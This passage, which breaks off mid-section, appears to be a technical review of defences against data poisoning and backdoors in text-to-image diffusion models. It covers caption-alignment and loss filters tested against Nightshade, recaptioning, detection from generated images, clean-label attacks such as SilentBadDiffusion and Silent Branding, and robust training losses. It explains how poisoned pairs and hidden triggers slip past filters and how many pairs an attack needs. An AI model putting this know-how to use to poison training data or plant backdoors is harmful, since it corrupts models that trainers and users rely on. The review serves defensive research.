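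The alignment filter found 89% of the crude poison, with a precision of 91%. On Nightshade poison, its recall fell to 47% and its precision to 63%. The loss filter also found 47% of the Nightshade poison, with a precision of 73%. Removing everything the alignment filter flagged lowered the attack success rate by less than 4 percentage points, and the loss filter lowered it by less than 5. On average, 159 of the 300 poisoned pairs remained after filtering, and about 100 are enough for the attack to work.

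The developers attribute the alignment filter's failure to a difference in training. Diffusion models use image encoders trained to reconstruct pictures in fine detail, whereas CLIP was trained to match pictures with descriptions and depends more on a picture's overall content. A perturbation designed for a diffusion model's encoder therefore has little effect on CLIP. The loss filter is weak because web data contains so many odd but unpoisoned pairs that high loss is common among clean data.

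How easily a filter can detect a triggered backdoor depends largely on the backdoor's target. Of the three kinds of target in BadT2I, only the object swap creates an obvious mismatch between caption and picture. A black-and-white photograph of a dog still fits a caption about a dog, and so does a colour photograph with a small patch. Both filters should therefore detect such pairs much less easily than crudely mislabelled ones, even though the attacker has not tried to evade CLIP.

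### Why 91% precision can become 1%

The loss filter and the alignment filter had the same recall on Nightshade poison and the same false positive rate, but their precision differed by ten points. The difference must come from the test sets. If a share $\pi$ of the pairs is poisoned, a filter with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ has precision

$$P = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Solving this for $\pi$ gives the mix of poisoned and clean pairs implied by each reported precision. The last column applies the same recall and false positive rate to a dataset in which one pair in a thousand is poisoned.

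| Filter and poison | Recall | False positive rate | Reported precision | Implied share of poison in the test | Precision at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, crude | 89% | 10% | 91% | 53% | 0.9% |
| Alignment, Nightshade | 47% | 10% | 63% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Loss, Nightshade | 47% | 10% | 73% | 37% | 0.5% |

Poisoned pairs make up less than half of any web dataset. In a dataset of one million pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, the filter would discard 99,900 of the 999,000 clean pairs at a false positive rate of 10%. It would also catch 890 poisoned pairs and miss 110 if the poison is crude, or catch 470 and miss 530 if the poison is Nightshade's. In either case, more than 99% of the discarded pairs would be clean.

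Whether the poisoned pairs left after filtering are enough to succeed depends on the attack. In *Nightshade*'s experiments with one million training pairs, 500 crude pairs aimed at one word made the model draw the wrong object in 77% of pictures, as judged by a CLIP classifier, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 92%. An attacker left with 110 crude pairs would probably fail. But 200 Nightshade pairs achieved a success rate above 84%, so an attacker left with 530 would still have more than twice as many as needed for that rate.

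The developers also found that the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs rises in proportion to the number of clean pairs related to the targeted word. Success therefore depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs, and the filter removes some of both. If it discards clean pairs evenly across words, filtering cuts the ratio to 12% of its previous value for crude poison (0.11 divided by 0.90) and to 59% for Nightshade's. An attacker could compensate by publishing about eight times as many crude pairs, or 1.7 times as many Nightshade pairs.

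Nightshade's counts don't establish how many poisoned pairs an attack with a rare trigger needs, because a rare trigger has no clean pairs to counteract the poisoned ones.

The trainer could combine the two filters and discard whatever either one flags. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 72% of the Nightshade poison, leaving 281 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs, and would also discard 19% of the clean data. That is still too many poisoned pairs, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, since an odd picture tends to score badly on both filters.

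A trainer with billions of pairs may not mind losing a tenth of them, but it matters which pairs the filter removes. Nightshade's developers point out that unusual clean examples help a model with unusual requests, and a loss filter removes those examples. An alignment filter has a similar bias. If CLIP represents a painter's name poorly, the painter's correctly captioned pictures may score as low as mislabelled ones.

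The developers also tested a check that counts how often each word appears and flags sudden increases. In ten comparisons between random samples of 500,000 pairs from the same collection, about 19% of words differed in frequency by more than 30% by chance. Adding 300 poisoned pairs changed the frequency of most attacked words by less than 30%. Another check computes the update that each pair would make to the model's weights and looks for outliers. With 1% of the data poisoned, it found less than 32% of the poison at a false positive rate of 10%.

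Counting words might work better against a rare trigger, because its frequency rises suddenly from zero. But so does the frequency of new product names, usernames and misspellings, and someone would have to investigate each one.

### Replacing the captions

The trainer can replace every caption instead of judging which ones to keep. In automatic recaptioning, the trainer runs each image through a captioning model, discards the original text and trains on the new pairs. This method needs no threshold and loses no images. Some developers already recaption images to improve data quality, so for them the defence could require almost no extra work.

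Recaptioning should remove crude poison, since a competent captioner describes a cat as a cat. But when Nightshade's developers recaptioned all the images with BLIP, a widely used captioning model, and trained on the result, the attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points. BLIP's captions often contained the poisoned word or a related one, because the pictures look like what the attacker's captions describe. For example, a correct caption for a Nightshade picture of a dog is "dog", which is also the caption the attack needs.

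Recaptioning should work better against text triggers than against concept poisoning, while the reverse is true of alignment filtering. A captioner that receives only the image cannot reproduce a zero-width space, a Cyrillic letter or the phrase "I love diffusion", so replacing the original captions removes the trigger from the training set. The poisoned images remain, but nothing in their new captions distinguishes them from other images of the same things. The Nightshade experiment did not test a text trigger, however.

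Recaptioning has two weaknesses. First, the captioner may not recognise the painters, places and people named in the original captions, so the trained model can no longer learn those names. Trainers who mix original and generated captions to keep the names would also keep some of the triggers. Second, the captioner itself may be compromised. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which deals mainly with poisoned preference data, cites an attack on the vision-language models (which take images and text as input and produce text) that write captions. If an attacker has trained such a model to describe certain pictures in a certain way, recaptioning spreads the poison through a dataset that was clean.

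A milder remedy for triggers made of odd characters is to strip invisible characters from every caption and flag words that mix alphabets, which loses almost nothing. Wang and colleagues, who built SilentBadDiffusion, anticipate such cleaning and require their trigger to be ordinary language that it would not remove.

### Looking for poison in the generated pictures

A trainer can also let the model learn from the suspect data and then examine the images it generates. Pan and colleagues explore this idea in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on two small photograph collections, ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (fifteen), and trained a smaller diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10. The target class was garbage trucks in ImageNette, binoculars in Caltech15 and deer in CIFAR-10. They gave the target class's caption to marked pictures from the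 other classes. The mark was either a black-and-white square a tenth of the image's size or a faint Hello Kitty pattern blended over the whole picture. They did not change the training loss.

On ImageNette, with the square and a poisoning rate of 10%, 73.4% of the pictures that the model drew for "A photo of a garbage truck" had the mark. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification, because the mark is more common in the output than in the data. The comparison with 10% is misleading, though, since all the marked pictures share one caption. If $N_t$ images belong to the target class, $N_{nt}$ belong to the others and the attacker marks a share $p$ of the others, the marked share under the target caption is

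$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}$$

For ten classes of equal size and $p=10\%$, this training share is 47%, so the model amplified the mark by a factor of about 1.5. The table gives the same comparison for other settings, with training shares again calculated for classes of equal size.

| Collection and poisoning rate | Marked share under the target caption, training | Marked share, generated | Wrong object with mark | Right object with mark |
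|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

Guidance is probably part of the reason the mark is more common in generated pictures than in training pictures, since the mark appears with only one caption. Pan and colleagues found more amplification at higher guidance scales, especially at a poisoning rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produced fewer pictures that were both wrong and marked.

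The poisoning rate also affects what goes wrong in the generated pictures. At 1%, most of the marked pictures show the right object, such as a proper garbage truck with a square on it. From about 5% upwards, most show the wrong object. The table shows a gradual shift between 5% and 10%, although Pan and colleagues call it a phase transition, and on ImageNette the share of correct trucks with a mark rises slightly. At low rates, checking whether pictures match their prompts would therefore miss the poison, while checking for repeated marks could find it.

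Pan and colleagues measured the benefit for detection by applying three detectors from work on image classifiers, first to the training images and then to the generated images. All three rely on a classifier trained on the poisoned data. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the classifier's output, and a very small part suggests a planted mark. STRIP blends the image with others and checks whether the classifier's output stays the same. FCT measures how far the classifier's internal features shift when the image is transformed.

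The AUROC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, with gains from 0.001 to 0.252 and an average gain of about 0.06. On ImageNette with the faint pattern, Cognitive Distillation's AUROC rose from 0.561, little better than chance, to 0.766 at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 1%, it rose only from 0.553 to 0.581, so amplification helped little in a case where detection was already weak.

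This procedure requires the trainer to train a suspect model first. Each suspect model took about 24 hours to train, and each diffusion model used four GPUs, even though the datasets were tiny compared with web-scale collections. A marked picture from the generator shows that the training data contains marks, but the trainer must still find and remove them, then train again.

Triggered backdoors are harder to find this way, because amplification makes a target easier to recognise once it appears but does little to make it appear. Pan and colleagues saw the mark because they asked for garbage trucks, and an auditor can easily try every class name but can't try every phrase. They also compared their attack with BadT2I on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, with a patched cat as the target. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 38.4% of the pictures from the BadT2I model had the patch, compared with 24.8%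 for plain poisoning. But BadT2I's captions contain a text trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know it has no reason to type it.

Pan and colleagues also tested putting the mark on images that occurred more than once in the training set. The model then copied its training images more closely and generated more wrong pictures. With 5% of ImageNette poisoned, the share of generated pictures that were both wrong and marked rose from 33.8% to 37.8%. With 10% poisoned, it rose by only half a percentage point. Removing duplicates, which many trainers do anyway, would take away this small advantage for the attacker.

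The paper's largest improvements concern image classifiers. Pan and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 classifier on the poisoned ImageNette photographs and another on pictures from the poisoned diffusion model. With the square mark and a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time on the classifier trained on photographs and 0.65% of the time on the one trained on generated pictures. Accuracy was 99.4% for the first classifier and 96.9% for the second. The diffusion model had turned mislabelled pictures into correctly labelled ones that carried a mark. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time on the classifier trained on generated pictures.

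At a poisoning rate of 1%, the reported attack success rate drops below 2% on ImageNette. On Caltech15, it was 47.7% with the attack that uses a faint pattern and 29.6% with one that warps the picture slightly. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack that makes a diffusion model draw correct pictures with hidden triggers. Classifiers trained on those pictures acquire a backdoor, so generated data can pass a backdoor on as well as dilute it.

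Another experiment used a diffusion model as the classifier, choosing the label that gave the lowest denoising loss for each picture. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 62.4%, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Ignoring the highest 10% of the loss values, which tend to lie where the backdoor mark is, reduced it to 13.6%. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the diffusion classifier without this step was almost as vulnerable as the ordinary one. The experiment tested marked input pictures, so its figures don't measure how well a text-to-image model resists a triggered prompt.

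### Poison that matches its caption

*The Alignment Illusion* attributes the practical difficulty of such attacks to the mismatch in crude poisoned data. This gives attackers an incentive to remove the mismatch, and several attacks already do so.

The failure of older clean-label attacks on diffusion models is poor evidence that poisoned images are harmless when they match their captions. *HalluProbe* (2026), which deals with backdoors in vision-language models, describes clean-label backdoors as stealthier but generally less effective than mislabelled ones. Pan and colleagues tried a clean-label attack designed for classifiers on Stable Diffusion. The model learned the mark and amplified it, but none of its pictures showed the wrong object. The attack's added noise is meant to confuse a classifier and had little effect on the diffusion model. Nightshade, whose perturbations target the diffusion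 model's own encoder, did make the model draw the wrong object.

SilentBadDiffusion, whose captions all fit their pictures, shows how little a filter may have to work with. Wang and colleagues also set an exact limit on how closely a poisoned image may resemble the copyrighted one. They measure resemblance with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, and require that

$$\max_{x \in \text{poison}} F(x,x^t) < \max_{x \in \text{clean}} F(x,x^t) - \gamma$$

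where $x^t$ is the copyrighted image, $F$ is the similarity and $\gamma \geq 0$ is a margin. In words, at least one clean image must resemble the work more than any poisoned image does. A trainer who removes images in order of their resemblance to the work would therefore delete clean ones before reaching the poison. Opt-out schemes, under which a company deletes an artist's images on request, don't stop the attack either, since it does not need the work itself in the training data. Alignment and whole-image similarity thus both give the filter almost nothing to detect.

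*Silent Branding Attack* removes the text trigger as well. It inserts a company's logo into existing pictures, such as on a backpack, and leaves the captions unchanged. Each edited picture must stay close to the original by measures that can include CLIP similarity, so an alignment score should barely change. A preliminary experiment fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture the model generated, even for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". With eight invented logos and six real ones, the paper reports high success rates without a loss of image quality, both on large collections of high-quality images and on small sets for teaching a model a style.

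To count the logos, the researchers used an object detector that finds anything resembling a logo and a second network that compares each find with the real one. A trainer could run the same search on the training data, but the comparison requires a copy of the logo. However, a trigger-free attack is unusually easy to detect in the model's output because the logo has to appear for ordinary prompts, while an attack activated by a secret phrase leaves no such evidence. A trainer who generates a thousand ordinary pictures has a fair chance of noticing that many backpacks have the same emblem.

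A triggered attack whose captions match its images is the hardest for a data filter to catch. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes an attack of this kind that adds nearly invisible noise to the images. Its trigger is a combination of synonyms and rearranged syntax, so the captions contain no strange word for a filter to find. The paper presents this as the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image models, although SilentBadDiffusion already used matched image-caption pairs and a trigger prompt in 2024.

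Its abstract claims that the attack has a high success rate, preserves normal behaviour on other prompts and evades "mainstream defenses, including commercial content filters". Content filters block harmful or indecent material, so a harmless-looking photograph with a true caption would pass them anyway. Evading them is therefore weak evidence that the attack can evade a filter built to find poison. The claim about matched captions is a more serious problem for alignment filtering, because there would be no mismatch between image and caption to detect.

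### What else a filter could measure

A modern vision-language model can read a long caption, list what the caption leaves out and detect when it calls a cat a dog. It would probably catch more crude poison than CLIP and discard fewer clean pairs because of unusual vocabulary. But the caption in a Nightshade pair does fit the picture, so a filter that checks only for fit would correctly pass it. BLIP failed because it described the pictures correctly, and greater accuracy would not fix that.

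Checking for details that the caption omits would be more useful. A model that lists every visible object could flag the same undescribed emblem in hundreds of pictures. Such an attack is easier to detect across the collection than in a single pair. Silent Branding is designed to make detection hard in each individual picture, but it works because the logo recurs. SilentBadDiffusion also repeats material, since its fragments all come from one image. A copy detector that compares parts of pictures rather than whole pictures might find those fragments, though it would also flag stock photographs, book covers and popular logos.

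Nightshade's developers suggest a customised alignment model that responds to their perturbations as the text-to-image model does. The ordinary alignment filter fails because, for a perturbed picture of a dog, CLIP's features remain those of a dog while the diffusion model's encoder produces features closer to a cat's. A filter with access to both encoders could look for this disagreement without using the caption. The developers left the customised model for future work, so their 47% recall is for general-purpose filters not adapted to the attack.

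The tests assumed a defender who knows how the poison is made and has the model used to make it. Such a defender could produce as many labelled examples as necessary and train a detector on them. Anyone can do the same, since the developers have released Nightshade as a free application. Such a detector might do much better than 47% on today's perturbations. The attacker can then design the next perturbation to deceive the new detector too, and *Nightshade* notes that attacks on classifiers have often got past published defences in this way.

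*HalluProbe* suggests that defences that examine a vision-language model's behaviour in use may suit clean-label backdoors better than filtering the data, since they don't have to identify the poisoned examples. For a text-to-image model, this means screening its behaviour for backdoors in use instead of preventing them during training.

Detection is a smaller problem for artists who use Nightshade than for backdoor attackers. If a company detects the artists' pictures and leaves them out of the training set, the artists have what they wanted, and Nightshade's developers describe detection as a kind of "do-not-train" filter. A backdoor attacker gains nothing from poison that the trainer removes, and so has a strong reason to test it against public filters before releasing it.

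## Experiments with robust losses on corrupted training data

A trainer who cannot find the corrupted pairs in a dataset can instead limit how much each one changes the model. Researchers have tested this on diffusion models mostly with accidental corruption, such as stray images or added noise.

### How the pseudo-Huber loss limits an outlier

Let $x$ be the error in one of the numbers that the network predicts. Half the squared error, $x^2/2$, has the derivative $x$, so an example's pull on the prediction grows in proportion to its error. The pseudo-Huber loss and its derivative are

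$$H_\delta(x) = \delta^2\left(\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{x}{\delta}\right)^2}-1\right), \qquad H_\delta'(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1+(x/\delta)^2}}$$

where the trainer chooses $\delta > 0$. For errors much smaller than $\delta$, the square root in the derivative is close to 1 and the pull is almost $x$, as before. For large errors, the root is slightly more than $|x|/\delta$, so the pull approaches $\delta$ but never reaches it. With $\delta = 0.1$, a small and a large error compare as follows:

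| Error | Pull under half the squared error | Pull under pseudo-Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0999 |

The outlier has 40 times as much influence as the ordinary example under squared error, but about 2.2 times as much under the pseudo-Huber loss.

The loss limits the gradient for each predicted number separately. Stable Diffusion's latent code for a 512 by 512 pixel image has 16,384 numbers, so a training pair that is wrong everywhere can still have a large total effect. The loss also doesn't limit how much a given output gradient changes the weights, which depends on the network.

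Robust losses have a drawback even when the training data is clean. To reproduce the distribution of its training data, a diffusion model must learn to predict the mean, which is the best prediction under squared error. The best prediction under the pseudo-Huber loss lies somewhere between the mean and the median.

### Changing the limit with the timestep

Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, try to reduce this price by making $\delta$ depend on the timestep $t$:

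$$\delta_t = \delta_0^{\,t/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of timesteps. With $\delta_0 = 0.1$, the limit falls from 1 for an almost clean latent to 0.1 for pure noise. Generation starts from noise, and the team at Huawei considers these early steps the most vulnerable to outliers. They want the loss to behave like squared error in the final steps, which restore fine detail.

The mixing formula gives another reason for the schedule. An error in the network's estimate of the underlying picture produces an error in its noise estimate that is $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t/(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}$ times as large. A picture error of 2 becomes a noise error of 6 when $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.9$, but only 0.2 when $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.01$. A fixed $\delta$ of 1 would hardly affect the second case.

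To test the loss, Khrapov and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on seven new subjects and styles, one at a time. They used DreamBooth, a method for training a model on a subject from a few pictures, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Each training set had 6 to 17 pictures. They replaced 0%, 15%, 30% or 45% of a set with pictures from the other sets, chosen for their low CLIP similarity to the clean ones.

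Their measure of damage starts from LPIPS, a distance between two pictures based on the features of an image-recognition network. They take $1-\text{LPIPS}$ as the similarity between generated pictures and clean reference pictures, and subtract the similarity that a model reaches after training on the clean set. A score of 0 means that the corruption did no harm, and a negative score means that the pictures became less like the subject. These are the scores at 45% corruption after 2,000 training steps, with $\delta$ or $\delta_0$ set to 0.1:

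| Subject or style | Squared error | Fixed pseudo-Huber | Scheduled pseudo-Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| Style of "lordbob" | −0.42 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Drake, a game creature | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Maxwell the cat | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Style of David Revoy | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| A cat named Shoan | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| A toy | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

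The table shows the scheduled loss doing better than squared error in five of the seven cases, although the appendix reports all but one. It averages about −0.10, half the damage of squared error at −0.20. The fixed version averages −0.21, so on this evidence a robust loss without the schedule brought no overall benefit.

In the two cases where the scheduled loss did worse, the corruption had barely hurt the model trained with squared error. A trainer who doesn't know whether a dataset is corrupted could therefore make a model worse by switching to the scheduled loss. The datasets are also tiny, and the score measures how much similarity changes rather than how high it is, so a loss that learns a subject poorly from clean pictures has less similarity to lose.

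Khrapov and colleagues got their worst results when they reversed the schedule, making $\delta$ largest at high noise. They also found that the loss in Diffusers, a popular software library, lacked the leading factor of $\delta$. This omission only rescales the loss when $\delta$ is fixed, but when $\delta$ changes, it gives some timesteps much more weight than others. Schedules that used this version of the loss did far worse.

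The same team adapted a speech generator to 14 new speakers, using 16 recordings of each speaker and 4 of someone else. Average similarity to the right voice dropped only slightly under either loss, but the worst samples resembled the speaker more closely under the scheduled loss throughout training.

Khrapov and colleagues mention backdoors as a reason for their work but did not test one. They also avoided testing the strongest poisoning methods, because that would look like an attempt to remove the protection artists put on their pictures. They expect the loss to fail if an attack corrupts the entire dataset. The main advantage of the loss is that it requires almost no extra computation, whereas filtering or recaptioning means running another model over all the data.

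Moradi and Paynabar (2025), in *RDDPM*, judge that this work shows initial promise but lacks theoretical justification and concrete evidence. They treat noise prediction as an ordinary regression problem and apply two standard robust methods, the Huber loss and least trimmed squares. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to $\delta$ and linear beyond it, while least trimmed squares drops the examples with the largest errors from each training batch. Trimming could remove a poisoned pair's influence completely, but denoising error also depends on the timestep, so trimming may discard clean pairs that were assigned a difficult timestep.

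The task was to find defects in photographs of manufactured goods. The model learns what normal products look like, redraws a suspect photograph, and marks where the redrawn version differs from the original. If the training data contains defective items, the model learns to redraw their defects too, and so can miss them. With about 19% defective images in training, the Huber version raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78 for defect types in the training data and from 0.69 to 0.71 for other types. These gains are small, and the experiment could not test text triggers because the models receive no captions.

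*Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (2026) replaces the equal weighting of training examples with weights derived from other measures of distance between distributions. It reports that two such measures did better than standard robust losses on contaminated versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though these experiments again tested random corruption rather than a backdoor trigger. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (2026) extends this research to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

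### Letting the model ignore part of the data

Another approach relaxes the requirement that a model reproduce its whole training distribution. Dao, Ta and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset*, do this with unbalanced optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport looks for the cheapest plan that moves one distribution onto another and has to account for every part of both. The unbalanced version replaces that requirement with penalties:

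$$\min_{\pi}\ \int \tau\, c(x,y)\, d\pi(x,y) + D_1(\pi_1 \,\Vert\, \mu) + D_2(\pi_2 \,\Vert\, \nu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution, $\nu$ is the distribution of training images, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $y$. The plan $\pi$ has marginals $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ penalise their differences from $\mu$ and $\nu$. The best plan skips an outlier if it is so far from everything else that reaching it costs more than the penalty for skipping it. A larger $\tau$ increases the cost of movement, so the plan leaves out more of the data.

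Dao and colleagues built this into DDGAN, a diffusion model that generates a picture in a few large steps and trains each step against a second network that distinguishes real results from generated ones. They found that the obvious combination worked badly, because adding noise provably brings the distributions of outliers and clean images closer together as $t$ grows. So they have the network predict the clean image at every step and apply the transport cost to that prediction. With 5% contamination, this change and a related adjustment gave an FID of 4.37, compared with 6.94 for the obvious combination.

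This complicates the argument for the pseudo-Huber schedule. Outliers may do the most damage at high noise, as Khrapov and colleagues believe, but a method also has the least information for recognising them there.

In the main experiment, handwritten digits contaminated the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Digits in the training data | DDGAN's FID | Robust model's FID | Digits in DDGAN's output | Digits in the robust model's output |
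|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.76 | 3.43 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.81 | 4.37 | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 7% | 9.55 | 5.17 | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 14.77 | 6.98 | 9.8% | 3.8% |

DDGAN generated digits about as often as they appeared in its training data. The robust model generated far fewer, but its advantage shrank as contamination increased.

The robust model's advantage shrank when the outliers looked more like the clean data. Dao and colleagues contaminated a celebrity face dataset with 5% outliers. The robust model improved the FID from 12.95 to 9.29 when the outliers were digits and from 9.83 to 7.86 when they were churches, but only from 6.48 to 5.99 when they were upside-down faces.

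On clean data, the robust model improved the FID from 3.75 to 2.95 on CIFAR-10, from 7.64 to 5.60 on the faces, and from 21.79 to 11.50 on STL-10, another set of small photographs. It also covered slightly more of the variety in each set. Still, Dao and colleagues warn that a large $\tau$ could remove rare but legitimate images when noise has made them hard to tell from outliers.

The experiments did not test a backdoor and used no captions. The digits are a consistent group, unlike random noise, so the result shows that a method can ignore many similar outliers at once. But handwritten digits look nothing like photographs, while the target of a backdoor can be an ordinary picture of a cat that is unusual only in combination with its caption. A text-to-image version would have to match image-caption pairs rather than images alone. If it matched images separately for each caption, the target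 images would be the only ones it had for the trigger.

### Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training, a well-known defence for classifiers, trains a network on inputs altered to cause the largest possible error. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a purpose other than protection from attackers.

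During training, a diffusion model receives real images with exactly the right noise. During generation, it receives its own previous output, which is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate from step to step. Wang, Yi and colleagues prepare the network for this by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert u\rVert \le \eta}\ \left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t+u,\,t) - \epsilon - \frac{u}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

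The perturbation $u$ is the one of size at most $\eta$ that causes the largest error. The training target includes a rescaled $u$ so that the network learns to remove the perturbation as additional noise. Finding the exact worst case would be slow, so the training code takes a few steps that change $u$ to increase the error, and updates the network after each one. This takes about as much compute as ordinary training with the same number of updates.

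The method helps most when generation uses few steps, because each step is then larger and less accurate. With ten steps of a standard sampler on CIFAR-10, the FID was 15.88, against 21.94 for a model that received the same amount of extra training without perturbations. With 50 steps, it was 3.34 against 4.34. A text-to-image test used a fast version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, trained to generate images in at most eight steps. With eight steps, its FID improved from 12.62 to 10.68 and its CLIP score barely changed.

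These experiments used training data with no poisoned pairs or triggers. The perturbation also changes the noisy image but not the caption, so the objective does not discourage the network from responding to an unusual phrase.

Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, do test corrupted data. They released a first version in 2025 under the title *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* and note that Wang, Yi and colleagues, despite a similar loss, had not shown robustness to noisy data. Their loss keeps the ordinary denoising term and adds a second one:

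$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 + \lambda_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t+u,t) - [\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+u]\rVert^2$$

The added term requires the prediction to shift by exactly the perturbation. Adversarial training for classifiers instead requires the output to stay the same, but a denoiser that ignores changes in its input cannot remove noise. When the researchers tried that requirement on CIFAR-10, the FID rose to 356.9.

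They then added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images, at two strengths, without telling the model which images were clean. They measured the FID against the clean images:

| Collection | Noise | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.2 | 28.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces) | None | 3.49 | 19.83 |
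| CelebA (faces) | 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | None | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

The method brings large gains on noisy data, but on clean data its FID is four to six times as high as that of standard training, an increase Briglia and colleagues call slight. Images from the models trained on clean data also look smoother and have less background detail. Training takes about 2.5 times as long. A version with random perturbations needs less compute, but its FID of 79.21 on CIFAR-10 at the weaker noise level is worse than that of standard training.

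The success with 90% corruption depends on the kind of corruption, so it doesn't show that defences in general can work without a clean majority. Gaussian noise is centred on the clean image and consists largely of fine grain, so a method that smooths the data recovers something close to the original. Smoothing doesn't correct a mismatched image and caption, such as a picture of a cat captioned as a dog.

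In this study, an attacker with full access to the model perturbs the intermediate images during generation. The adversarially trained model withstands this better than the standard model, with an FID of 19.29 compared with 49.8 when a quarter of the steps are attacked. Briglia and colleagues report no experiment in which poisoned captions plant a trigger.

Their model also produced fewer near-copies of its training images, which may matter for backdoors because SilentBadDiffusion relies on a model's ability to reproduce a particular image. It is unclear whether less copying would weaken that attack, since the attack also depends on combining fragments, and the comparison used CIFAR-10 without captions.

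### Why poison can survive a loss that handles outliers

Corrupted pictures never made up more than 45% of a set in the DreamBooth experiments, so the robust loss could favour the clean majority. Examples containing a rare trigger have no such majority. The combined effect of errors also depends on their direction. Suppose 200 examples each pull a prediction with strength 0.1. If they pull in random directions, most of the effect cancels and the combined pull is typically about $0.1\sqrt{200}$, or 1.4, but if they all pull the same way, it is 20. Limiting the strength of each pull does not remove this fourteenfold difference.

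The limit does delay learning of the poisoned value, and a calculation with a single number shows roughly by how much. Suppose the prediction for a triggered caption starts at 0, every poisoned pair has the value 1, and training proceeds in very small steps. Under half the squared error, the prediction comes within 0.1 of the poisoned value after 2.3 units of training time. Under the pseudo-Huber loss with $\delta = 0.1$, it takes about 9.4 units, or four times as long. The factor of four is only illustrative, because a real network shares its weights among many captions. Under either loss, longer training still brings the prediction to the poisoned value.

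Some poisoned examples aren't outliers. SilentBadDiffusion's captions match their images, so these pairs need not have larger errors than ordinary ones, and a robust loss then has no unusually large errors to limit. Nightshade's changes are small in the pixels but large in the latent code, so a method that smooths away small latent perturbations would probably not remove them.

Robust losses might do better against concept poisoning, where the training data also includes clean pictures of the poisoned word. The DreamBooth experiments are the closest to this situation, but their stray pictures had little in common, while an attacker would choose pictures that all teach the model the same wrong meaning. Repeating the experiments with 45% of the pictures showing one other object would be a suitable test.

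The scores in these experiments measure a model's ordinary output, so they would not reveal a backdoor. Testing whether a robust loss prevents one would require training two models from the same starting weights on the same poisoned pairs, one with the robust loss and one with the plain denoising loss, and counting how often the trigger works during training. BadT2I's patch would be a good backdoor to test, because Zhai and colleagues have already shown that a model can learn it from poisoned data under the plain denoising loss. Researchers have tested other changes to the loss, such as restricting the timesteps or masking part of the image, on deliberately poisoned data.

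## Perturbing captions or text embeddings during training

A robust loss leaves the caption alone, whereas condition perturbation alters it at random each time a pair comes up in training. The training code can alter the words themselves by deleting, replacing or inserting some, or by picking one of several captions for the image. Or it can add a random vector $\delta$ to the caption's embedding, which turns the denoising loss into

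$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c+\delta) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Researchers developed both forms of perturbation to improve image quality or reduce copying, and the case for using them against backdoors rests mostly on inference from those results.

### Noise in the embedding

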